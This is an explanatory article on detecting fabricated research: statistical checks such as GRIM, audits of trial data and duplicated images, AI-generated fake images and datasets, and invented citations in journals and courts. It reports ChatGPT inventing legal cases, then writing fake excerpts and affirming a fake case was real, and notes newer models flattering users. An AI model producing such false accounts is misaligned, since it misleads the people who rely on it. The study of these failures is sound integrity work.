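A system that reads only the text cannot detect some faults. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes manuscripts with planted contradictions, such as a number in the abstract that conflicted with the results, or a description that did not match its figure. In some manuscripts, only the figures could reveal the error. The instructions may matter too, since asking for a review does not necessarily mean asking for errors to be checked. *FLAWS* (2025) notes that human reviewers may judge each criterion less well when they assess several at once, and proposes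 that AI point out possible errors for them to verify.

Whether this saves work depends on the false alarm rate, which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 faults. The other comments may identify real weaknesses in the original papers or imaginary ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a better design, in which AI systems review a clean copy of each paper as well as three copies with planted faults. Even a clean copy can contain its authors' own mistakes, so someone still has to check the comments. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked by hand 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published papers.

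GPT-5.5's 71% isn't directly comparable with the 29% that BMJ reviewers managed on their first paper, because the papers and faults were different, and Greenhalgh stopped after three flaws while GPT-5.5 wrote dozens of comments. Studies that directly compare models with human reviewers are of limited help, because *AI as a peer reviewer* reports that they have mostly rated how well the reviews were written. The best models probably do find more of the visible faults than a busy person with two hours to spare. But models that see only the manuscript, like human reviewers, can't check whether the 200 patients existed.

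## Testing numbers and images for consistency

A reviewer who can't see the patients can still check whether any group of patients could have produced the reported numbers. Real data have regularities that nobody has to plan. When people answer a question in whole numbers, the answers add up to a whole number. Taller patients tend to weigh more, clinics see few patients on Sundays, and photographs of two tissue samples never share the same specks. Someone who makes up a results table has to build in each of these regularities deliberately, and will probably think mainly about the numbers readers look at, such as the size of the effect.

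Readers seldom notice when numbers break a constraint, because each number looks reasonable by itself and finding the conflict between them usually takes a calculation.

### Averages that cannot occur

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, describe one of the simplest such calculations. (GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".) Suppose a paper reports that 25 people answered a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that their mean answer was 3.47. The total of their answers must be a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. The closest possible means are 3.44 and 3.48, so either the reported mean, the number of people or the description of the answers must be wrong.

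With 25 people, a mean can end in only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a made-up mean has a one in four chance of passing. Six made-up means would all pass about once in 4,000 times. The test weakens as groups grow. With 75 people, six made-up means would all pass 18% of the time, and with 100 or more people every pair of decimals is possible. Averaging several questions has the same effect, because 25 people who each answer five questions give 125 answers.

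GRIMMER extends the idea by testing whether a standard deviation is possible given the mean and the number of people (described in scrutiny's *GRIMMER*). SPRITE reconstructs sets of answers that would fit the published summary, so a checker can judge whether they look plausible. The program statcheck recalculates p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work) from the other statistics in a paper. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), statcheck processed about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of them.

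Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles. Of these, 71 had means that they could test, and 36 of those contained at least one apparently impossible mean. Presumably far fewer than half of psychology articles are invented, so most of these flags must have innocent causes. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and got usable answers for nine. All nine contained real reporting errors, but Brown and Heathers don't describe any of the nine data sets as invented. Some authors had misstated the number of participants or overlooked missing answers, and one had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula. In one article, Brown and Heathers had mistaken an average of several questions for a single question. They never received the other 12 data sets, and authors who had invented their data would have had the most reason not to send them.

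GRIM is therefore very good at finding errors, but a flag is only weak evidence of fabrication. Further arithmetic can sometimes distinguish a typo from fabrication. In an example from Brown and Heathers, two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, which gives a test statistic of 2.31. If the author mistypes the first mean as 5.63, GRIM flags it. The paper still reports 2.31, but the mistyped mean would give 3.36, and this mismatch suggests a typo. If the paper instead reported 3.36, someone might have typed invented means into an online calculator.

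### Too little variation and groups that match too well

Altered data often vary too little. *Can I trust this paper?*, a guide to judging research, explains that people who adjust data to fit a hypothesis tend to remove extreme values. The amount of variation should also differ between groups. If the true standard deviation is 10, a standard deviation calculated from 20 people will typically be off by about 1.6. Six groups of 20 with standard deviations all between 9.9 and 10.1 would therefore be suspiciously similar.

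Low variation can also have an innocent explanation. A study may recruit only people aged 60 to 65, or each value may be the average of several readings. Authors also confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is ten times smaller for 100 patients. If a table prints one pooled standard deviation for every group, the six figures will match.

Randomised trials allow a stricter test, because chance decides which patients go into which group. If each group has 100 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the groups' average ages will typically differ by a year or so, and will be within 0.1 years of each other only about 6% of the time. Matches that close on five unrelated measurements would occur by chance in about one trial in two million. Someone who invents a trial may produce such matches because readers expect the groups to be similar. Groups that differ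 too much are also suspicious.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Devon, applied this baseline test to 5,087 published trials. More than 80 had extreme results, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. But researchers sometimes balance their groups for age or sex on purpose, which makes the groups more alike than they would be by chance. Measurements such as height and weight are also related, so multiplying their probabilities exaggerates how unlikely the results are. Mislabelling standard errors as standard deviations makes ordinary differences between groups look enormous.

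A faulty procedure can have the same effect. In PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of Mediterranean diets, the investigators assigned some participants by household or clinic instead of individually. Chance alone would produce baseline differences as large as the trial's less than once in 10²¹ trials, and the journal retracted the paper. Yet in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) blames deceit for all the false data he had found before, except in PREDIMED.

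### What patient data reveal

Carlisle was also an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he examined all 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough to justify retraction.

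| | Trials | Judged to contain false data | Judged "zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical paper had about ten baseline numbers he could test, while a typical spreadsheet had about 4,500 cells. In the spreadsheets, he coloured repeated values, plotted each column, looked for recurring sequences and counted how often each final digit appeared. He had carefully edited one trial's paper through five revisions and published it before he saw the data. When he sorted the 536 rows of its spreadsheet by age, height and weight, he found copied blocks that had not been visible in anything he had read.

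A few trials showed signs of fabrication that were visible without a spreadsheet. One reported 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 patients and 66 of 100, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of this would be about one in four billion.

Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random, so the comparison between 44% and 2% isn't a fair experiment. Until March 2019 he asked for data only when something made him suspicious. He obtained 16 spreadsheets this way and judged eight (50%) false. After that the journal routinely asked for data from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, India and Egypt. He judged that 59 of the 137 spreadsheets from this period (43%) contained false data, so selecting trials by suspicion had raised the rate only a little.

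Selection by country doesn't explain the gap either. Carlisle's counts by country show that he found false data in about 7% of trials from those seven countries before the change and about 40% afterwards. The true rate is unlikely to have risen sixfold in the spring of 2019. He had probably been missing most of the false data until then, and the 2% mainly reflects how little a summary can reveal. But the 44% can't be applied to trials in general, since he saw few spreadsheets from other countries.

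The baseline test would have been a poor substitute. With a threshold of p < 0.01, it flagged 25 of the 526 trials. If Carlisle's judgements are correct, it caught 12 of the 73 trials with false data, missed the other 84%, and raised 13 false alarms.

Carlisle's judgements are the weakest part of the study, as he acknowledges when he writes that the paper "records my opinion". He used "false" for copied figures and duplicated rows, but also for impossible values and incorrect calculations, which can be honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors. Carlisle also counts 73 trials with false data in one part of the paper and 74 in another. Even "zombie" covered incompetence as well as lying, so *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* is wrong to describe the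 26% as trials with fabricated data.

Carlisle also knew who had written each trial and where. He trusted authors less if they had already submitted a zombie trial, and he asks whether he had magnified a bias against China and Egypt. Sequential unmasking withholds this kind of contextual information from fingerprint examiners. Nobody re-examined the spreadsheets without this information, so his false alarm rate is unknown. He certainly missed some cases. In one trial he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data.

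Later work at the journal supports his main point. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that identifying a problematic trial often depended on individual patient data. The problematic trials had fewer authors and all came from single centres, but otherwise looked much like the rest. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how, from June 2023 to February 2024, the journal requested data and statistical code for every trial it sent to reviewers, so that it did not select trials by country or suspicion.

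### The same picture twice

Images can break constraints too. Biologists often use a western blot, a photograph in which dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains. Every blot has its own smudges and irregular edges, so two experiments should never produce identical blots.

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang searched for such repeats in 20,621 papers from 40 journals. Bik checked every paper herself, using special software only to adjust colour and contrast. Her two colleagues reviewed the duplications she suspected, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, as they did for 90% of the papers she had picked out. They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%.

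| Type of duplication | Papers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same image used for two experiments | 230 | Often an honest mix-up of similar files |
| An overlapping image, shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 | More likely to be deliberate |
| Parts of an image copied or altered | 196 | More likely to be deliberate |

These images had passed peer review, although the repeats were visible to the naked eye. To find them, referees would have had to compare each panel with all the others, and a referee who is thinking about what an experiment means has little reason to do this. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects images before publication, had a rate of 0.3%, compared with 12.4% at the worst journal. Inspection probably explains part of the difference, but some authors may also avoid a journal that checks.

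Requiring three people to agree should keep false alarms low, but the two colleagues saw only images that Bik already suspected, so their checks weren't blind. Nobody knows how many duplications she missed. She also compared images only within each paper, so she couldn't catch one taken from an earlier publication. Software can search more widely, and *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes how one publisher of microbiology journals has adopted it. Audits of narrower fields and single journals have found problems in 6% to 40% of papers, according to *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*.

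### Judging synthetic images

A search for duplicates works when the fabricator has reused something. An image an AI system generates from scratch may have no duplicate, so the checker has to judge whether it looks real.

*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) tested 816 students on eight real and eight synthetic microscope images of mouse kidney tissue. All of them knew that some images were synthetic. The 526 "experts", mostly undergraduates who had worked with tissue images before, classified 69.3% of images correctly. Students without this experience classified 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. Experienced pathologists might do better, but a fabricator could also improve the images. Images from a model trained on 15 real images were harder to spot than images from a model trained on three.

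RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study that also tested people without a warning. Its 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, half of which ChatGPT had generated, and then said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. After the researchers told them about the fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly, and 70% in a second set of chest X-rays from another system.

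In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, Hall (2026) reports that 7 of 17 radiologists (41%) spotted the fakes without a warning. The other ten looked through a set that was half fake without realising it. Once warned, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The warning helped, but the two percentages can't be compared directly because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of images. With so few participants, the true share of radiologists who would notice unprompted could be anywhere from about 18% to 67%. It may well be lower in a hospital, where nobody asks afterwards whether anything seemed odd.

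The fake images tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines and clean fractures. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. Trainees even did better than their seniors in *When expertise fails*, a small study of dermatologists, though the test included only one synthetic image.

Fakes from newer image models seem harder to catch. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists, who missed more than half of the fakes. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 researchers with PhDs to judge western blots and photographs of tumours, including some that AI had altered to reverse the result. The researchers did no better than chance, although the test included only successful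 forgeries. Participants in all three studies below were judging whether images were genuine, so the results don't show what they would have noticed unprompted.

| Study | Participants | Misses | False alarms | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartung and colleagues | Students new to tissue images | 45% | 46% | 0.2 |
| Hartung and colleagues | Students with experience | 31% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Radiologists | 55% | 7.6% | 1.3 |
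| Luo and colleagues | Researchers with PhDs | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0 |

Wang's radiologists missed more fakes than the experienced students did, but they had a slightly higher d′, a measure of how well someone tells real from fake, because they rarely called a real X-ray fake. They were cautious about calling images fake even though 80% of the set was synthetic, a proportion they didn't know. They did much better when they could compare images. When a fake that a radiologist had missed was shown next to a real X-ray of the same disease, the radiologist picked out the fake about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A doctor or a journal referee seldom has a matching real image for comparison.

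### When the invented data fit

All these tests look for a mistake in the fabrication. Someone who makes up a mean of 3.47 for 25 people can fail GRIM, but someone who invents all 25 answers and calculates the mean from them cannot fail it. Similarly, if someone generates a complete set of patients from a realistic statistical model, the groups will differ by about as much as they would by chance, and no rows need to be copied.

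Language models can already fabricate data that sometimes passes forensic tests. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used customised versions of ChatGPT to create clinical datasets and then ran forensic tests on them. Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot* reports that the cruder datasets had names that didn't match the patient's gender, clinic visits at weekends and wrongly calculated ages. Four of the refined datasets passed as authentic.

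A realistic model is harder to build in some fields than in others. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) examines fabricated measurements of an electrical short circuit. The noise looked natural, and the current rose with the voltage, as it should. But the data fit Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, far too closely. They deviated from it by about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while real measurements deviated by about 10⁻³. A specialist who knows how real equipment behaves can catch such a fabrication if the fabricator's model gets the physics wrong.

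Asking for original records is a stronger check because it can expose fabricated data even when they are perfectly consistent. *Can I trust this paper?* describes an editor who asked for the raw data behind 41 papers with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21, and the editor rejected 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the paper. Some authors may have lost their files or had privacy obligations, so this doesn't prove that all 40 papers were fabricated. Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped original images, and RSNA reports a proposal to attach a cryptographic signature to each X-ray when the technologist takes it.

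A spreadsheet of patient data is only a copy, and someone can invent it along with the paper. The strongest evidence comes from records the researcher doesn't control, as with a painting's ownership history. If a fifth of the patients in a large trial never existed, an inspector who looked for ten randomly chosen patients in the hospital's own files would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one missing, however realistic the invented patients' blood pressures were.

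## Finding invented citations

A reference is easier to check than a patient because libraries and databases index most published research. Anyone with a browser can search for a cited paper in records that the citing author does not control. Even so, reviewers and editors have let through thousands of references to works that do not exist. Most studies call these "hallucinated" citations, after the usual term for a language model's false statements.

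### The parts of an invented citation

GPTZero, a company that makes an AI-text detector, found 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by what was wrong with them.

One invented citation names nine researchers in electrical power, a real engineering journal and the year 2020. The nine did publish together that year, but their paper had a different title, volume and page numbers. Another gives a working preprint number, but it leads to a different paper by different people.

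| Part | Why it passes a glance | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | They are often real specialists in the field | Their publication lists |
| Title | It uses the field's vocabulary and suits the topic | A search for the exact title |
| Journal, year and pages | The journal exists and prints such work | The contents page of that issue |
| Identifier | The link opens a real paper | The title of the paper that opens |

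Invented references may carry more familiar names than the average reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched the names in suspected inventions to real researchers where possible. These researchers had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. A reviewer who recognises a name has some reason to trust the reference, but a language model has seen the best-known names most often and may use them in references it invents.

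By Ansari's coding, about a third of the 100 citations carried an identifier, such as the DOI that publishers register for each article, that belonged to another work. Because identifiers seem the hardest part of a citation to fake, someone who clicks the link and sees a scholarly article, but doesn't check that it is the one cited, becomes more confident in the citation.

Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, calls references assembled from pieces of real ones "Frankenstein" citations (Longreads, 2026). Ansari put 27 of the 100 citations in a similar category and 66 in a category for complete inventions. The boundary between the two is blurry, and Ansari coded all the citations alone. The paper's main finding, that every citation combined several kinds of fault, is less striking than it sounds because the procedure assigned each citation both a primary and a secondary fault.

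One of the 100 invented citations lists its author as "Firstname Lastname". Spotting that takes no expertise, so the reviewers probably never read the reference list. Authors don't always read their own lists either. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 94 researchers and found that 41.5% said they copied ready-made entries without checking them, and 44.4% said they took no action when a reference looked suspicious.

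### Leaving the page

Looking harder at the reference would not have helped with most of the others. The best-known evidence for looking elsewhere comes from *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), in which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess unfamiliar websites.

In one task, historians, students and fact-checkers compared articles on bullying from two American paediatricians' organisations: the profession's main body and a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and weigh its layout, logo and references. The fact-checkers left almost at once and searched in new tabs for what others had written about the organisation. They were much faster, and all of them judged the main body's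 site more reliable. The historians were divided, and most students preferred the splinter group's site.

The sample was small, with ten people per group, and fact-checkers check unfamiliar sources for a living. But the result makes sense, because historians are trained to read a document closely, and a website's owner controls everything a close reader can find on it.

A librarian named Waite used the same approach on an article about mental health care after bowel surgery, according to Retraction Watch. Acting on a hunch, she searched for every reference and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist. The author said she had submitted the list by mistake, which she connected with a brain injury. She then supplied a second list with more non-existent works, and finally one with real references.

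A list that bad is easy to expose. Anyone who looked up two of the 14 references at random would have had a 99% chance of finding an invented one. But 49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers contained only one or two invented references. If one reference in 50 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Checking all 50 at two minutes each would take 100 minutes, which is most of the couple of hours Martyn allows for an entire review.

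### From the identifier to the claim

A full check has five steps:

1. Open the identifier and compare the title that appears with the title in the reference.
2. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in more than one database.
3. Compare the authors, journal and year with the record. A wrong year is usually a slip, but a completely different list of authors is a warning.
4. Open the work itself, since a search result may be only an echo of somebody else's reference list.
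5. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim.

The second step is the most productive. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, an early study of the problem, found that simple search-engine queries reliably identified invented references. When the search is inconclusive, a checker can write to the supposed author. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an editor who contacted scholars after finding false citations to their work. One scholar, Sarah Richardson, had seen such citations from her students but was surprised to be named in one.

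The first four steps establish whether the work exists, and software can do most of them. Only the fifth shows whether the work supports the claim. For example, a real, correctly cited drug trial that found no benefit cannot support a claim that the drug works. Zhao and colleagues consider such misused real references more common and harder to detect than invented ones. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that an automated check found all of its references but did not establish that each source supported the claim beside it.

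### Phantom references before ChatGPT

People cited non-existent works long before language models did. The publisher Elsevier used a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format a reference. In 2017 the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing reported that nearly 400 papers had cited it. Most seem to have done so because their authors forgot to delete the example from a template.

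Phantom references stay in circulation because authors copy them from other papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury traced such copying through misprints that recur in citations to famous papers. According to Nair's account for the editing company Enago, they concluded that authors copy roughly 70–90% of citations from other reference lists. An author who copies a reference may still have read the paper, so the figure does not measure how much authors read.

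Search engines can then make a nonexistent paper look real. Google Scholar creates an entry marked "[CITATION]" for works it knows only from other papers' references. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one ghost reference that many people would have blamed on a chatbot and found it in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Zhao and colleagues report that Google Scholar entries of this kind have multiplied since 2024. Their audit accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so a nonexistent paper cited often enough would have passed.

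Models may also learn invented citations from each other's output. Ansari found one of the invented NeurIPS citations in an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it, and suggests that a model had learned it there. The same kind of model may also have produced it twice, or a person may have copied it.

### What the 2026 audits counted

Five large counts of invented citations appeared in 2026, each using a different definition. For the data Ansari used, GPTZero's software searched the web and several databases, and staff then examined each reference it flagged. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built RefChecker, a program that searches several databases and then the web. They count a reference as invented if the work doesn't exist or its list of authors is substantially wrong, and they ignore wrong years and journals.

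For the years before ChatGPT, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of cited titles they could not trace. They treated that share as the normal level of typing errors and database gaps, and attributed the later excess to language models. They did not try to decide which individual references were invented.

In an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues checked the references in biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive. Of the 97.1 million references they verified, 4,046 were probably fake, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The fifth count comes from ACL, the main conference on language technology. Its organisers ran an automated check on accepted papers shortly before publication, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed every flagged citation.

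| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | 100 invented citations in 53 papers (1.1%) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from four conferences | About 1 in 20 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 has at least two likely cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers | An estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 |
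| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million biomedical references | A rise from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers between 2023 and early 2026 |
| ACL | Papers accepted for ACL 2026 | More than 100 papers rejected |

The first two audits found different rates of invented citations at NeurIPS. GPTZero found at least one in 1.1% of papers, and Russinovich and colleagues found at least two in about 5%. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Russinovich and colleagues include real works cited with the wrong authors and describe their cases as "likely", whereas people at GPTZero confirmed each case, which removes false alarms but also drops any invention they were unsure about. GPTZero's list also includes a real paper whose citation omits two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference.

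The two biomedical figures are even further apart. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were invented. Their papers have about 51 references each, so this would be roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Tay reports that Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about one twenty-seventh as many.

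This is partly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have none. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a later study by the same group, describes their typical case as a plausible but non-existent title whose number led to an unrelated paper. The figure of 51.3 is therefore almost certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate a lower bound, but it assumes that nothing else has changed since 2022. If authors now cite more web pages or new preprints that databases have not yet indexed, some of the excess consists of real works. The total of 146,932 also assumes that the trend up to August continued to December.

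Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of invented references also varies by field, from 0.21% in biology preprints to 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of working papers in social science and law. Counting papers instead of references makes the problem look much larger, because a paper with 50 references has 50 chances to include an invented one.

Despite these differences, the audits all found that invented citations became much more common after 2023 and that ordinary review stops only some of them. Zhao and colleagues matched 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected articles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says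 analysis*. Review worked better at ACL, where reviewers had identified many non-existent references in other submissions before the final check.

### How automated checkers create false alarms

A program has to extract a reference from a document, split it into authors and title, and find a matching record. A failure at any of these stages looks just like an invented citation.

Zhao and colleagues' first search matched 95.1% of references. If they had stopped there, they would have reported over five million missing works. They then used a language model to remove web pages and other non-academic material, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. Some of the remaining references were still not invented, so the team subtracted a baseline.

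İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, shows what can happen without such precautions. In the first version of this audit of 50 survey papers about language models, İlter reported that 17% of citations could not be found and treated this as a sign of widespread invention. İlter then rechecked the 939 suspect citations and found that none was invented. The software had, for example, copied extra text after valid DOIs, so the links failed. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

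The second version worked from the papers' source files and never counted a failed search as proof that a work didn't exist, which in effect allowed an inconclusive verdict, as handwriting examiners do. İlter resolved the remaining cases by hand and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit had therefore raised 939 false alarms and missed all 13 invented references. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or journal. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of these nine.

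Someone has to interpret the warnings that even a careful tool gives. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* used RefChecker to check 26 references and got 19 warnings. All were harmless, such as a warning about a reference to the preprint of a paper that had since appeared in a journal.

Asking a general-purpose model to check citations is riskier. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 caught many invented citations but also flagged nearly half of the real ones. The same article reports that CiteAudit, a specialised tool, is 97.2% accurate. If it were wrong about 2.8% of genuine references, it would still wrongly flag one or two references in a typical list of 50. Because invented citations are rare, most of its flags would be false alarms.

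Checking is cheap if people examine only the flagged references. One of Russinovich and colleagues' scans cost about four cents a paper. At that rate, scanning all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900. Human review of the flags is expensive, but it matters most when a flag can get a paper rejected. ACL withdrew its acceptances only after people had confirmed the flags, and the authors must now resubmit through the normal process.

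An auditor's accusations can also be hard to check later. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) points out that some conferences overwrite a paper when its authors correct it, so nobody can see the reference that caused the complaint.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who cite a precedent can expect an opponent to look it up, because the opponent may want to show that it doesn't apply. An invented citation is therefore harder to hide in a court filing than in a journal article.

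In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline in New York, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. In 2023 his lawyers cited several cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies, and they submitted what appeared to be excerpts from the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. One of these lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and relied on its answer that it was. This check was no more independent than comparing the Hitler diaries, which Kujau forged, with handwriting samples he had also forged.

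The judge then looked outside the document. American case citations give a volume and a starting page, and the volume and page given for the main invented decision led to a different case from a different court. The decision's docket number, which a court assigns to each case it files, belonged to an unrelated case. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that it did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000.

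Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In October 2026, Hetzscholdt wrote in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that over 2,000 court cases had led to sanctions. The figure probably comes from Charlotin's database, which also lists cases that ended without a sanction, so it is safer to read it as a count of all cases, with or without sanctions. The count also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed.

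Newer models do not necessarily reduce the work of checking citations. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from the Princeton research centre CITP, describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the rate later rose again, reaching 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document. If the rate of invention halves while the number of citations doubles, a clerk has twice as many citations to check and finds as many fakes as before.

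Giving a model access to a legal database helps only partly. Naboulsi cites error rates of 17–33% for commercial research tools that search case law before they answer. Those errors include citing real cases that do not support the answer, so the opponent's lawyers still have to read the decisions they find.

### Are invented references disappearing?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline may refer to a Stanford study that the Russian journalist Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). The researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first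 described them. They also found that the newest models hardly ever cited works that did not exist.

Other recent studies are less encouraging. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, from September 2026, reaches the conclusion in its title. Naboulsi, writing in November, says that newer models invent references less often, but still do so. He cites earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

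These findings don't necessarily conflict. The best models can improve while a group of 26 models remains unreliable overall, and the biomedical study also tested whether models gave the details of real papers correctly. Results also depend on whether the model can search. In a test of difficult conversations reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. These rates cover many kinds of false statements, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5. It is quite plausible that the newest models rarely invent references when they can search.

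Invented references would take longer to disappear from print, because many people use older or free models, articles take months to appear, and authors copy from reference lists that already contain invented entries. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data, which end in 2025. The rate that Topaz and colleagues measured rose by only 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first seven weeks of 2026, after a twelvefold rise since 2023. This could be the start of a plateau, but seven weeks is too short to tell. None of the five audits covers papers written with the models of late 2026, so the headline is a reasonable guess about the newest models but hasn't been tested for the literature.

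If this prediction proves right, checkers will lose a useful warning sign. An invented reference shows that the author never opened the work. A model that searches well will instead cite real papers on the right topic, which pass the first four steps of the check whether or not they support the sentence. Spinellis observes in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* that once an impressive bibliography is easy to produce, its length and breadth no longer show that the author put in effort or understood the subject.

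## Recognising machine-written prose

A reader who has no time to check references might still hope to recognise machine-written text. Regular contact with such text helps more than professional standing. In 2023, academic linguists did no better than guessing, while freelance editors and writers who often used chatbots in their work later judged nearly every article correctly. Here, a miss is a machine-written text that a reader takes for human writing.

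### Credentials without exposure

In *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, Casal and Kessler (2023) tested 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of leading applied linguistics journals. Each rated four research abstracts on a seven-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". The abstracts came from a set in which half were by people and half by ChatGPT. The reviewers were right 38.9% of the time (44.1% for human abstracts and 33.7% for ChatGPT's), and nobody got all four right. Casal and Kessler counted "not sure", the middle of the scale, as a wrong answer, so this result doesn't mean that the reviewers were worse than chance. Someone who picked points on the scale at random would have been right 43% of the time (3/7).

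Seven of the reviewers later explained their choices. They tended to attribute smooth, connected writing to people and awkward passages to ChatGPT, which was correct in two of nine cases. Judging by specific detail was correct in two of seven, and judging by the author's "voice" in one of five. These numbers are tiny, but most of the reasons relied on the assumption that good writing is human writing, which was no longer safe by 2023.

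Reviewers of medical abstracts did better. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023), four members of the researchers' own laboratories each read 25 abstracts, knowing that ChatGPT had written some of them. They correctly identified 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for ChatGPT's, a d′ of about 1.5. One likely reason is that ChatGPT had only the title and the journal's name to work from, and the reviewers thought the abstracts they suspected were vague and superficial. Casal and Kessler had first made ChatGPT summarise each full article, so it had real details to include.

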